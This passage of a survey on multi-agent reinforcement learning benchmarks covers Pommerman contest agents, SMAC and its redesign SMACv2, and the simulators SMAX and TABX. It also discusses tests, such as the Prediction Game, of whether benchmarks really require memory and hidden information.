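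Osogami and Takahashi (2019), in *Real-time tree search with pessimistic scenarios*, avoid most of this tree by looking far ahead along only a few paths. Their agent dypm works as follows when other players are near:

1. It simulates one step for each of its own six actions.
2. From each resulting board, it generates a single future at least ten steps long. In this future, the other agents do not choose between moves. The program places a copy of them on every square they could have reached. On open ground, one opponent would occupy 5 squares after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three.
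3. It counts the combinations of square and time step from which it could still survive to the end. This count is its survivability, S. It makes a similar count for each of the other agents it can see.
4. It chooses the action with the highest value of

(S of itself × S of its ally) / (S of one enemy × S of the other enemy)

Suppose that moving left gives survivabilities of 40 for the agent, 60 for its ally, and 20 and 50 for the enemies. The value of that move is (40 × 60) / (20 × 50) = 2.4. If laying a bomb lowers the agent's survivability to 30 and the first enemy's to 10, the value rises to (30 × 60) / (10 × 50) = 3.6, so the agent lays the bomb. To make dypm more aggressive, Osogami and Takahashi capped the agent's own survivability, so that safety beyond the cap doesn't raise the value.

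The imagined future is impossible, because no opponent can be in 25 places at once. But it takes little compute, and an action that leaves many ways to survive in it is usually safe in the real game. Osogami and Takahashi varied the number of steps for which the copies keep spreading. Raising that number from zero to three increased dypm's win rate from 92.6% to 99.7% against SimpleAgent, the scripted player supplied with the game, and from 36.9% to 77.8% against a team of dypm agents with no pessimism. A fourth step reduced losses from 5.1% to 4.2% but raised ties from 17.1% to 22.7%, because overly cautious agents win less often.

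When no other player is close, dypm doesn't use search and instead follows hand-written goals such as breaking walls, collecting power-ups and exploring unseen areas.

### The contests of 2018

The organisers held a small free-for-all contest in June 2018, with eight entrants and no prizes. A team led by Yichen Gong won 22 of its 35 matches with an agent that used hand-written rules to set intermediate goals and tree search to reach them. An average entrant in a four-player game wins at most a quarter of its matches, so 63% is a large lead. Márton Görög came second with 8 wins. *Developing a Successful Bomberman Agent* (2022) describes Görög's agent, an improved SimpleAgent, as hand-crafted and rule-based.

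The team contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in December 2018, had 25 participants. The top three teams all used tree search. Takahashi's Hakozaki won and Osogami's dypm came third, both using pessimistic scenarios. Görög's Eisenach came second with a conventional tree search, which reached an average depth of only two steps despite a fast C++ simulator. Navocado and Skynet, both teams of trained neural networks, came fourth and fifth.

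Teams left the contest after two defeats, so there were too few games to rank them reliably. Hakozaki and dypm never played each other. Osogami and Takahashi therefore ran 1,000 more games between each pair of the top five. The table shows each team's combined results from its 4,000 games against the other four.

| Team, by place in the contest | Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
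| 1. Hakozaki | Pessimistic search | 2,308 | 1,322 | 370 |
| 2. Eisenach | Conventional search | 2,326 | 552 | 1,122 |
| 3. dypm | Pessimistic search | 2,617 | 689 | 694 |
| 4. Navocado | Learned | 298 | 1,157 | 2,545 |
| 5. Skynet | Learned | 112 | 958 | 2,930 |

The three search teams won 87% of their 6,000 games against the two learned teams and lost less than 3%, a gap too large to be chance. Osogami and Takahashi caution that their computer may have suited the learned agents less well than the contest machines did.

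The ranking of the search teams depends on how ties count. dypm has the most wins, and Hakozaki has the fewest losses. If a tie counts as half a win, Hakozaki barely leads, with 2,969 points to 2,961.5. A benchmark in which cautious players often tie needs a fixed rule for counting ties to determine which agent is best.

### What the learned agents lacked

Skynet's two agents used the same neural network, which Gao and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimisation, the method behind IPPO and MAPPO. Since the game's only reward comes at the end, they added smaller rewards for useful events during play. They also gave the network a map of what the agent had last seen on each square now hidden by fog. A hand-written filter removed any action that led into flames or a dead end and blocked bombs near the ally. Without such help, learners tend to blow themselves up and then stop using bombs.

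The network trained first against opponents that stood still, then against opponents that dodged but laid no bombs. It won about 70% of games against the motionless team. Its win rate against the dodging team never reached 20%, and nearly all the other games were ties. By the contest deadline, it had played about 115,000 games, all on boards that did not shrink.

Skynet had also learned less about fighting than its results against SimpleAgent suggested. It won about 70% of games against a team of SimpleAgents, but only about 10% against CautiousTeam. CautiousTeam uses SimpleAgents with one rule changed so that they lay a bomb only when it is certain to kill. According to RBC Borealis, the research institute that built Skynet, CautiousTeam came seventh in the contest.

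Search and learning overlapped more than the ranking suggests. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that Navocado, the best learned team, used a shortest-path search. Osogami and Takahashi tuned their search agents through self-play. Boney, Ilin and colleagues (2020) combined the two methods more fully in *Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner*. Their planner searches using the full game state, including hidden power-ups, and a neural network learns to predict the planner's choices from what a player can see. In free-for-all Pommerman, the network learned the planner's strategies from a few hundred games.

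None of these results measures teamwork separately from individual skill. Allies share a reward no matter which of them earned it, so a good team score does not prove that they helped each other. RBC Borealis concluded after the contest that effective cooperation in Pommerman was "still an open problem".

### Messages in 2019, and better learners since

The 2019 team contest, again at NeurIPS, used Team Radio. Görög won, followed by Paul Jasek and Yifan Zhang. Neoteric, an agent with hand-written rules, came fourth. Entrants could decide in advance what each word sent over the channel meant, so agents did not have to invent a language. *Sample Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Adversarial Games with Limited Teammate Communication* (2020) describes an approach that did this. It also started by imitating existing play, added intermediate rewards and blocked disastrous actions. With limited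 computing resources, the resulting agents beat the previous year's learned agents.

*TLeague* (2020) made further gains with self-play, training a team from scratch through matches against other learning agents. A single network controlled both allies, choosing each one's actions from that ally's own view. The team beat both SimpleAgent and Navocado.

Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, went further with a curriculum followed by self-play. Their agent first faced opponents that stood still, then opponents that moved but laid no bombs, and finally opponents that laid bombs at random. It advanced whenever it won 55% of its games. During this stage, it received

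r = α · e + (1 − α) · R, with α = 1 − tanh(1.2x)

Here e is a small reward for collecting items and laying bombs, R is the reward for the game's result, and x is the average number of enemies that die per game. If no enemy dies, α is 1 and only exploration counts. When one enemy dies per game on average, α falls to 0.17, and with two it is about 0.02. If a new phase makes the agent fail again, α rises and the agent goes back to exploring. In a comparison run where α fell on a fixed schedule, the agent never got past the second phase. Huynh and colleagues note that a better-tuned schedule might have helped.

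Five copies of the trained agent then played against one another and the three scripted opponents for 200 million steps, with no reward except the game's result. A stronger copy could replace one that won less than 45% of its games. The table gives the final agent's win rates.

| Opponent | Type | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleAgent | Scripted | 98.85% |
| Skynet | Learned, 2018 | 96.23% |
| Navocado | Learned, 2018 | 88.33% |
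| Neoteric | Scripted, 2019 | 87.69% |
| dypm | Search, 2018 | 30.00% |
| Eisenach | Search, 2018 | 8.89% |
| Hakozaki | Search, 2018 | 5.17% |
| gorogm | Search or messages | 4.35% |
| inspir | Search or messages | 4.00% |
| thing1 | Search or messages | 1.75% |

Learned agents had clearly improved since 2018, but they were still weaker than search agents. The defeats by Eisenach and Hakozaki are the most informative, because neither side could send messages. The opponents in the last three rows may also have benefited from communication, and Huynh and colleagues don't separate its effect from that of search.

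The percentages probably leave out ties. For example, no number of wins out of 100 games gives 98.85%, but 86 wins in 87 decided games does. Leaving out ties would also explain why the agent's overall rating was almost equal to dypm's even though it won only 30% of their games.

*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested language models that write game-playing programs and improve them between rounds of a tournament. The main tournament used four games, including chess and bridge. In an additional test, the models had to write Pommerman players, and almost all of the programs were ineffective. The Pommerman test measures how well a model can program a strategy, which is a different skill from learning one through play.

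### Did it become the Atari of multi-agent learning?

Resnick and colleagues hoped Pommerman would give multi-agent researchers a common test, as a collection of Atari games had done for single-agent research. It attracted early interest but did not become that common test. Within months of its release in 2018, more than 500 people had joined its online chat group, and volunteers had made more than half of the contributions to its code. Contest entrants rose from 8 in June to 25 in December. In 2020, Boney and colleagues still called it a popular benchmark.

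The founders had written that research contests disappear when organisers stop running them or participants stop entering. Pommerman's contests ended in 2019. Five years later, Huynh and colleagues still had to measure progress against agents from 2018 and 2019. Other recent mentions show that researchers know the game, but not that they still use it. *StarCraft+* (2025), for example, cites Pommerman among other environments but builds its own tests on StarCraft.

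Published results are also hard to combine into a common ranking because some agents play free-for-all, others play in teams, and some have filters that prevent fatal moves. Even scores against SimpleAgent, the opponent almost everybody uses, aren't directly comparable, because papers treat ties differently. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* reports ties separately, with about 70% wins in team games and about 40% in free-for-all against three SimpleAgents. *TLeague* counts a tie as half a win, and Huynh and colleagues apparently leave ties out of their figure of 98.85%.

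## StarCraft micromanagement and its redesign

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) appeared in 2019 and, unlike Pommerman, became a common test. Reviews cited by Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage* found SMAC in about 72% of recent papers on multi-agent learning. In 2022, a team that included three of SMAC's designers showed that agents could win many of its battles without observing the battlefield, and published a harder version, SMACv2.

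### One agent per soldier

In a full game of StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, constructs buildings and raises an army. SMAC includes only micromanagement, the moment-to-moment control of soldiers in battle, and gives each soldier its own agent. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat professional players at the full game, used one central controller for everything.

Each agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of every living soldier within a radius of 9 around its own. It receives nothing about dead or more distant soldiers, so it can't tell whether a missing ally has died or moved out of range.

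A living agent can stop, move in one of four directions or attack a particular enemy, and a dead one can only do nothing. That makes six actions plus one per enemy, from 7 on a map with one enemy to 70 on a map with 64. The environment also gives each agent an action mask, a list of the actions that are currently possible. The mask rules out attacks on enemies at a distance of more than 6. Since agents can see further than they can shoot, they have to learn to approach. But an agent can also tell from the mask which enemies are in range, even if it ignores everything else it observes.

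In the ordinary game, StarCraft units return fire without an order. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC) turns this behavior off for the learners' units but leaves it on for the enemy's. The game's scripted AI commands the enemy units and orders an attack at the start of each battle. Jin and colleagues note that SMAC sets this AI to difficulty level 7 on every map.

By default, the team receives one point per hit point of damage, 10 points per kill and 200 for winning, scaled so that the maximum is about 20. Against six enemies with 45 hit points each, the maximum before scaling is 6 × 45 + 6 × 10 + 200 = 530. A team that kills five enemies and then loses receives 275 points, or 10.4 after scaling, more than half the maximum. The default reward does not directly penalize the team for losing its own units. Researchers nevertheless rank algorithms by win rate, and a battle that reaches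 the time limit counts as a defeat. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

### Focus fire, kiting and the 14 maps

Two tactics decide many of the battles. The first is **focus fire**, in which allies attack the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. Suppose four soldiers face four enemies with 12 hit points each, and every unit fires once per step, removing one hit point per shot. If every soldier picks a different target, all four enemies live until step 12 and fire 48 shots. If the soldiers share a target, the enemies die at steps 3, 6, 9 and 12 and fire only 30 shots. The second tactic is avoiding overkill, which means not wasting shots on an enemy that is already about to die.

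In **kiting**, a long-range unit retreats from a short-range pursuer and shoots it along the way. The unit has to keep its distance for many steps before the enemy dies.

The names of most maps list the soldiers on each side. The 14 maps fall into three groups:

- Symmetric maps give both sides the same army. On 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight hand to hand.
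- Asymmetric maps give the enemy extra soldiers. On 5m_vs_6m, five Marines face six. MMM2 pits a healer and nine soldiers against a healer and eleven.
- Special-tactic maps require a particular manoeuvre. On 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers have to kite five Zealots for at least 100 steps. On corridor, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings, which also fight hand to hand, can't surround them.

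### The first ranking and its short life

The SMAC paper trained four algorithms five times per map, regularly pausing training to run 32 test battles. It also tested a script that makes the whole team attack the closest enemy until it dies. The script uses information from beyond the soldiers' sight range. The table gives win rates in percent for seven maps and the average over all 14.

| Map | QMIX | VDN | IQL | COMA | Script |
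|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 99 | 97 | 75 | 43 | 90 |
| 3s5z | 97 | 84 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| bane_vs_bane | 85 | 94 | 99 | 64 | 43 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 70 | 70 | 49 | 1 | 0 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MMM2 | 69 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| corridor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average of 14 maps** | 65.3 | 53.4 | 31.4 | 17.5 | 19.1 |

The two value decomposition methods, QMIX and VDN, scored highest. IQL, whose agents learn independently, came third, although it did best on bane_vs_bane, a battle between two armies of 24. COMA, which uses a centralised critic, averaged slightly less than the script. The designers attributed its weakness to inefficient use of data, since COMA learns only from fresh battles while the other three also reuse stored ones. The script scored zero on many maps, which shows that simple focus fire isn't enough on the harder ones.

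This ranking did not last. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) cites two 2021 papers that report near-perfect win rates on most maps, one by Chao Yu and colleagues on MAPPO and one by Jian Hu and colleagues on a better-tuned QMIX. Independent learners using IPPO also did well, even though they never use the full state. Scores this close to 100% make it hard to tell good algorithms apart. Ellis and colleagues suspected a more basic problem that harder maps alone would not fix.

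### Winning without looking

If a battle always starts from the same position and the same joint action always has the same result, a team with a fixed policy goes through the same states every time. Its soldiers could therefore replay a recorded list of actions without observing anything. Researchers call such a policy open-loop, because it depends only on the time step and the agent's ID number. A closed-loop policy also depends on what the agent observes.

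Ellis and colleagues used this idea to measure how much SMAC depends on observation:

1. They chose MAPPO and QMIX, which were both widely used and had very strong results on SMAC.
2. They trained a closed-loop version of each, which received the usual observations and the time step.
3. They trained an open-loop version, whose agents received only the time step and their own number. The full state remained available during training, as usual.
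4. They compared the win rates, using three training runs per map. They trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved.

Open-loop MAPPO matched the full version on 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane. On 27m_vs_30m and an additional map, 8m_vs_9m, it did clearly worse than the full version but still had a high win rate. It learned nothing on 2c_vs_64zg, where two large walking machines called Colossi face 64 Zerglings, but open-loop QMIX did well there and on MMM2. Neither open-loop version learned a good policy on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 5m_vs_6m.

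The open-loop agents still got some information about the game from the action mask. An agent could rank attacking enemy 3 above walking right. It would then walk right until the mask allowed the attack and start shooting, so a fixed ranking would look like a reaction. The experiment therefore shows that the time step and the mask together are enough to succeed on many maps, a weaker result than success with the time step alone. It still counts against SMAC, since the mask contains no information about health or allies' positions.

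The four failures also don't prove that those maps require observation, because training may have missed a list of actions that would succeed. On 2c_vs_64zg, for example, training with MAPPO didn't find an open-loop policy that could win, but training with QMIX did.

### Predicting values with everything hidden

Ellis and colleagues also tested whether a network needs to observe a SMAC battle to predict the team's value. On each map, they trained QMIX three times in the normal way and recorded 12,288 battles from each trained team. They then trained a second network to predict QMIX's estimate of the team's value at each step of these battles. In one condition, the second network received everything that QMIX had received. In another, they set every feature to zero, but the network could still learn how the value usually changes over a battle by counting the steps.

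The table gives the typical prediction error (the root-mean-square error) as a percentage of the average value.

| Map | Everything hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| corridor | 7.8 | 3.7 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 12 | 5.2 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21 | 14 |

When everything was hidden, the error stayed below 10% on all but two of the tested maps. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the observations add little to the value estimates and that SMAC battles unfold in much the same way each time.

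The table supports the second conclusion better than the first. On 2c_vs_64zg, hiding the features makes the error four times as large, and on corridor it roughly doubles. Small differences in value can also decide which action is best, so a prediction that is off by 8% may be useless for choosing between attack and retreat. This may explain why open-loop agents failed on corridor even though the clock alone predicts the values there fairly well. The open-loop experiment is stronger evidence about what agents need to see because it measures wins directly.

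### Why hidden information needs randomness

SMAC's limited sight range was supposed to make agents cope with missing information. If a battle always unfolds in the same way, it can't do that. Let sₜ be the state at time t, aₜ the joint action and f the fixed rule that produces the next state:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

If the first state is always the same and the team follows a fixed plan, each later state follows from the previous state and the team's joint action. The time step then determines the whole state, including everything outside an agent's view. An agent therefore can't learn anything from an ally's observations that the plan hasn't already taken into account.

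The two rescuers in Garrido-Merchán's example had this problem only because the victim wasn't always behind the same door. If the victim were always behind the left door, both would learn to go left and neither would need the other's signal.

Randomness is necessary for hidden information to matter, but it is not sufficient. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that

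- affects what another agent should do, now or later
- is unknown to that other agent
- can't be worked out from the other agent's own observations.

Hiding a fact that no agent can discover doesn't create meaningful partial observability, because no teammate could supply that fact. Without meaningful partial observability, each agent can ignore or work out whatever it can't see, and the task loses the feature that makes decentralised control so hard in theory.

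Agents in SMAC rarely need information from their allies, even when battles vary. Allies start close together, so they mostly see the same things. They also see further than they can shoot, so an agent can usually walk towards the nearest enemy and attack using only what it sees itself.

### What SMACv2 changes

SMACv2 keeps the game, the scripted enemy and almost all of the reward. Ellis and colleagues fixed a bug that could reward the learners when enemies healed, then made three larger changes.

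Each battle randomly draws its soldiers from three types within one of StarCraft's races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg. Each soldier has a 45% chance of being either of the two standard types and a 10% chance of being the special type. The special type is the powerful Colossus for Protoss, a healer for Terran, and the Baneling, which rolls into its enemies and explodes, for Zerg. A team of five can have 21 different compositions, and 59% of the teams drawn contain no special soldier. The enemy gets the same soldiers as the learners, plus randomly drawn extras on asymmetric maps.

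Starting positions vary randomly between battles. In some battles, the learners start at random positions on one side and the enemies start at the mirror-image positions on the other. In the rest, the learners start in the center with enemies on all four diagonals.

The original SMAC gave every unit the same sight range and the same attack range. SMACv2 uses the game's own values for each unit type, but sets a minimum attack range of 2 because the true values made melee attacks too difficult.

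SMACv2 has five scenarios for each race: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11 and 20 against 23. An agent no longer knows before a battle which type of unit it will control or where it will start. Test battles differ from training battles but are drawn from the same probability distribution, so SMACv2 tests whether agents can handle new combinations of familiar unit types, but not new types.

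### First results on SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues trained five methods for 10 million steps, three times per scenario:

- QMIX generally did best. It was far ahead of MAPPO on two of the larger Protoss scenarios. On the others, their final results were similar, but QMIX needed less experience.
- MAPPO was still improving on several of the larger maps when training stopped, so longer training might have changed the order.
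- IPPO performed almost exactly like MAPPO, which suggests that access to the full state helped MAPPO's critic very little.
- QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps, especially with 20 soldiers per side.
- The open-loop policy failed to learn on any map.

The learners won roughly half of their battles on symmetric maps but very few on asymmetric ones, especially when 20 soldiers faced 23. Zerg scenarios were the hardest for every algorithm.

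QPLEX's weak results may partly reflect less tuning. The researchers tried six combinations of settings for QMIX and nine for MAPPO, but used QPLEX's published settings. They also based the open-loop policy only on MAPPO, although only the QMIX version had learned to play the original 2c_vs_64zg without observing the battle. Even so, the contrast with the old maps is large, because open-loop MAPPO had matched the full version on four of them.

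The feature-masking test confirms the change. Hiding all features raised the error by at most 7 percentage points on the original maps. In the redesigned scenarios with five soldiers per side, it raised the error by 12 points for Protoss, 15 for Terran and 18 for Zerg.

To find out what made SMACv2 difficult, Ellis and colleagues removed the new features one at a time and retrained MAPPO on the scenarios with five soldiers per side. Without random starting positions, MAPPO won almost every battle. Limiting the variety of soldiers also made the task much easier in some cases, while returning to the old fixed ranges made little difference. A network without memory did clearly worse than one with memory but still learned reasonable policies. They conclude that SMACv2 is difficult mainly because agents must cope with many different battles, and that hidden information contributes less.

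### Only the first to see an enemy

Ellis and colleagues therefore added the extended partial observability challenge, which makes information about enemies private. The first agent to see an enemy can observe it whenever it is within sight. For every other agent, the environment makes one random draw. With probability p, the agent can see that enemy normally for the rest of the battle; otherwise, the enemy stays invisible to it, even at close range. If the first observer dies, the next agent with the enemy in range takes over its role, and the environment draws again for the others.

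The recommended setting is p = 0, which leaves one observer per enemy. There is no message channel, so a team of six can then focus its fire only if the observer guides the other five through its behavior, for example by moving towards the target.

The researchers also had to remove the action mask, because with it teams did about equally well at p = 0 and p = 1. They believe agents had learned to favor attacking strongly because the mask would block any attack that was out of range. An agent could then shoot an enemy it couldn't see. Without the mask, an impossible attack wastes the agent's turn. The challenge also gives the learners six soldiers against five, because in equal battles they struggled so much with basic fighting that hidden enemies made less difference.

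At p = 1, where all agents can see every enemy in range, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some scenarios. At p = 0, they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Results at p = 0.5 were almost as poor, although on average 3.5 of the six agents could see each enemy. QMIX's performance generally dropped less than MAPPO's between p = 1 and p = 0.

This gap measures how much hiding the enemies hurts performance, but not how much of that loss better teamwork could recover. Using movement to guide allies takes time and puts soldiers in danger, so even a perfect team might do worse at p = 0 than at p = 1. Ellis and colleagues do not estimate how well such a team could do.

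### Scores in 2025 and 2026

SMACv2 remains far from solved, even in its small symmetric scenarios. *MAGIC* (2026) compares a new algorithm, also called MAGIC, with five others, using five runs each. Here are the win rates, in percent, for three of the six.

| Algorithm | 3s5z (SMAC) | MMM2 (SMAC) | corridor (SMAC) | Protoss 5 vs 5 (SMACv2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 92.4 | 74.2 | 48.2 | 36.8 |
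| MAPPO | 94.1 | 81.4 | 54.8 | 47.5 |
| MAGIC | 97.8 | 87.3 | 83.4 | 66.5 |

QMIX and MAPPO score well below 100% here on two of the old maps, despite the near-perfect results of 2021. Other recent papers also report unsolved SMAC maps. Jin and colleagues strengthen the scripted enemy as their agents improve, and reach an average win rate of 40% on the hardest maps. *GRASP* (2026) reports 96.7% on MMM2 for its own method and 71.7% for MAPPO, about ten points below MAPPO's score in *MAGIC*. A SMAC score thus depends on the implementation and the amount of training as well as the algorithm.

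Progress on SMAC doesn't always carry over to SMACv2. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (2026) reports that its method did well on the original maps but not in short training runs on SMACv2. QMIX and MAPPO were trained for much longer, so the results don't show which method is better.

*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its algorithm earned slightly more reward than QMIX on SMACv2 but won about as often. The paper suggests that the difference is small because the payoffs in SMAC and SMACv2 nearly satisfy QMIX's condition that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. If so, these benchmarks give little advantage to algorithms that remove this restriction. The paper also argues that when reward and win rate disagree, reward is the better measure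 because the algorithms try to maximise it. Reward is a fair measure of the algorithms, but SMAC's stated goal is to win. A team can earn more reward by killing more enemies in battles that it still loses, so the disagreement points to a flaw in the reward.

Learning from recordings is harder still. *MASTARS* (2026) trains agents only on fixed collections of recorded battles. With the original recordings, the agents won an average of 19% of SMACv2 battles. Adding artificial recordings from a generative model raised this to 48%. On three easier SMAC maps, the same approach reached about 85%.

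The extended challenge has the lowest scores. *Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Li, Zhao and Pajarinen, 2026) reports results for p = 0 with five soldiers against five or six. Its system, COMPASS, gives each soldier a model that understands text and images and writes short programs to control the soldier. The table shows win rates in percent for COMPASS with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and for four trained algorithms.

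| System | Protoss 5 vs 5 | Terran 5 vs 5 | Zerg 5 vs 5 | Protoss 5 vs 6 | Terran 5 vs 6 | Zerg 5 vs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 27 | 38 | 21 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| MAPPO | 32 | 36 | 27 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| MAT | 39 | 36 | 32 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| CommFormer | 39 | 30 | 39 | 2 | 3 | 16 |
| COMPASS | 57 | 39 | 16 | 8 | 10 | 3 |

COMPASS leads clearly in only one column, and its agents had more information than most of their rivals. They combine what they see in a shared memory, which largely removes the challenge's limit on what each agent can see. Of the four trained algorithms in the table, only CommFormer also communicates. When Li and colleagues turned off communication, COMPASS's win rate in the first scenario fell from 57% to 6%. Its programs usually treated an enemy they couldn't see as absent and moved agents towards allies instead of attacking. The fall confirms that hidden information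 matters in this setting, but COMPASS's lead over QMIX is little evidence of which one handles it better.

COMPASS did poorly with Zerg units because it calls its model only every 10 to 20 steps, which is too rarely for fast melee combat. That model is well behind those of late 2026, so the results are a poor guide to what current models could achieve.

### SMAX: battles without the game

SMAC and SMACv2 run inside StarCraft II, which makes training slow. In 2019, one training run took 8 to 16 hours on a graphics card. *JaxMARL* (2023) introduced SMAX, which imitates StarCraft battles without running the game. SMAX uses JAX, a programming framework that can run many copies of a simulation at once on a graphics card.

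SMAX removes the overhead of the game engine but keeps the small battles and their tactics. Its scenarios include versions of 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 5m_vs_6m, and one in which each side has ten soldiers with random types and starting positions, as in SMACv2. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) uses all three. The simulated combat differs from StarCraft's, so a win rate on SMAX's 5m_vs_6m isn't directly comparable with one on the original map.

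A fast simulator also reduces the compute needed to test changes to the task. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the SMAX scenario fixed and varies several aspects of the enemy's behavior. SMACv2 does not test this, since it changes the armies and their positions but not the enemy's script. SMAC-HARD and StarCraft+ vary the opponent within StarCraft itself.

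### TABX: designing the difficulty

*TABX* (Lee, Oh and Lee, 2026) goes further by letting researchers build their own battles. It is also written in JAX, but it doesn't try to reproduce StarCraft. A soldier sees only a fan-shaped area in front of it and has to turn to look elsewhere. It can't select a target, so it has to face an enemy and strike when the enemy is within reach. The terrain can include lava that damages soldiers, swamps that slow them down and bushes that hide them. Scripted enemies come in five skill levels, and their tactics depend on their abilities. Fast soldiers try to attack from behind, and soldiers with a long reach keep their distance.

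The reward also differs from SMAC's. At each step, the team receives the change in

(average health of allies) − (average health of enemies)

where each soldier's health is a fraction of its maximum. Suppose five allies face five enemies. Taking a tenth of one enemy's health earns 0.02, and losing a tenth of one ally's costs 0.02. Unlike in SMAC, the team therefore pays directly for its own losses. At the end, it receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

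Lee and colleagues used TABX to study when a centralised critic helps, a question that SMACv2 had left open because MAPPO and IPPO performed alike. In some of their scenarios, each agent can see most of what matters, while in others the allies start back to back, so each sees a different part of the battlefield. In a scenario called clover, bushes also hide some of the enemies.

The researchers compared each critic's estimates with the average result of many simulated continuations. MAPPO's centralised critic was much more accurate when the agents saw different things, but had little or no advantage when each agent saw enough on its own. IPPO won more often than MAPPO in three scenarios where the full state added little. Across the experiments, larger critic errors went with lower rewards (correlation −0.82). The near-tie on SMACv2 fits these results if its agents usually see what they need,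 but Lee and colleagues did not test SMACv2.

They also built three battles in both TABX and SMAX, matching the soldiers and movement as closely as possible. TABX was harder on 2s3z and 6h_vs_8z because agents had to learn to aim. On 5m_vs_6m, the learners did worse in TABX than in SMAX at first, but better after about 2 million steps. How hard a battle is to learn can therefore depend on the simulator, even when the map's name and soldiers are the same.

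In a test with 100 different scenarios, TABX ran much faster than SMAX, because SMAX has to recompile its program for each new scenario and TABX does not. When the scenario stayed the same, TABX could be slower, especially with large teams and few parallel copies of the environment, because its rules require more computation per step.

Quick switching makes it possible to test whether agents can handle soldiers with abilities they never encountered in training, which SMACv2 does not test. Lee and colleagues trained MAPPO on many variations of health, speed and attack damage, using five methods for choosing the training battles. Every method's average win rate with unfamiliar soldiers was below 50%. When the researchers varied one property at a time, varying health led to much lower win rates than varying speed or damage.

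## Testing whether a benchmark needs memory and hidden information

A designer can hide information from agents without making the task depend on it. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a corridor called the T-Maze to check that an agent can remember. A sign at the entrance shows whether the reward lies up or down at the far end. The agent then walks to the junction and must turn toward the reward, so an agent without memory can only guess. If the designer moved the sign to the junction, the corridor would still be partially observable, since the agent sees only part of it at a time, but the agent could turn correctly without remembering anything.

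In a team, an agent may also lack information that only a teammate has seen. The open-loop test on SMAC showed whether agents needed to observe the battle at all, but it could not distinguish a need for memory from a need for a teammate's information.

### The Prediction Game

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2025) introduces a game in which agents succeed only by predicting one another. At every step, each of four agents chooses one of four actions and guesses what the other three will choose. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The shared reward is the accuracy of the guesses.

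The researchers trained four IPPO agents together, with and without memory. They also trained blind versions, which received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions. Then they replaced two of the four trained agents with partners that follow a fixed cycle of actions, repeating each one for a few steps (for example, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0). Each partner starts each episode at a random point in the cycle. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

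| Agents | Original team | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, with memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Sighted, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind agent without memory has the same input at every step, so it can learn only one fixed set of action probabilities. To score 9.23, each agent must have chosen the same action almost every time while the others learned to expect it. The sighted agents could have tracked their neighbours, but they did no better than the blind ones once their partners changed.

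Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch alongside the two cycling partners. Each partner started at a random point in its cycle, so no fixed guess would work against it. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles and predict the next action. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed to predict the partners' actions. The networks were therefore able to learn from observation and memory, but the original game did not require them to.

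Such a shortcut is easy to find in this game because the only thing to discover is the behavior of partners, who are free to make themselves predictable. The game proves that agents can score highly without any inference, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other benchmarks.

Training with varied partners has a similar effect in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained agents with memory alongside partners of differing skill, then tested them with new partners. They averaged 9.43 soups per episode over five kitchens, compared with 5.8 for agents with memory that had trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory.

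### Conventions, and a failure that resembles them

The habit that the first Prediction Game teams settled on is a convention, an arbitrary choice that agents trained together share and strangers do not know. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) gives a minimal example. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Pairs trained together settle on one of the nine and always score 1, but two players from different pairs usually pull different levers and score nothing. Only the 0.9 lever stands out, so it is the only one that strangers could agree on without talking.

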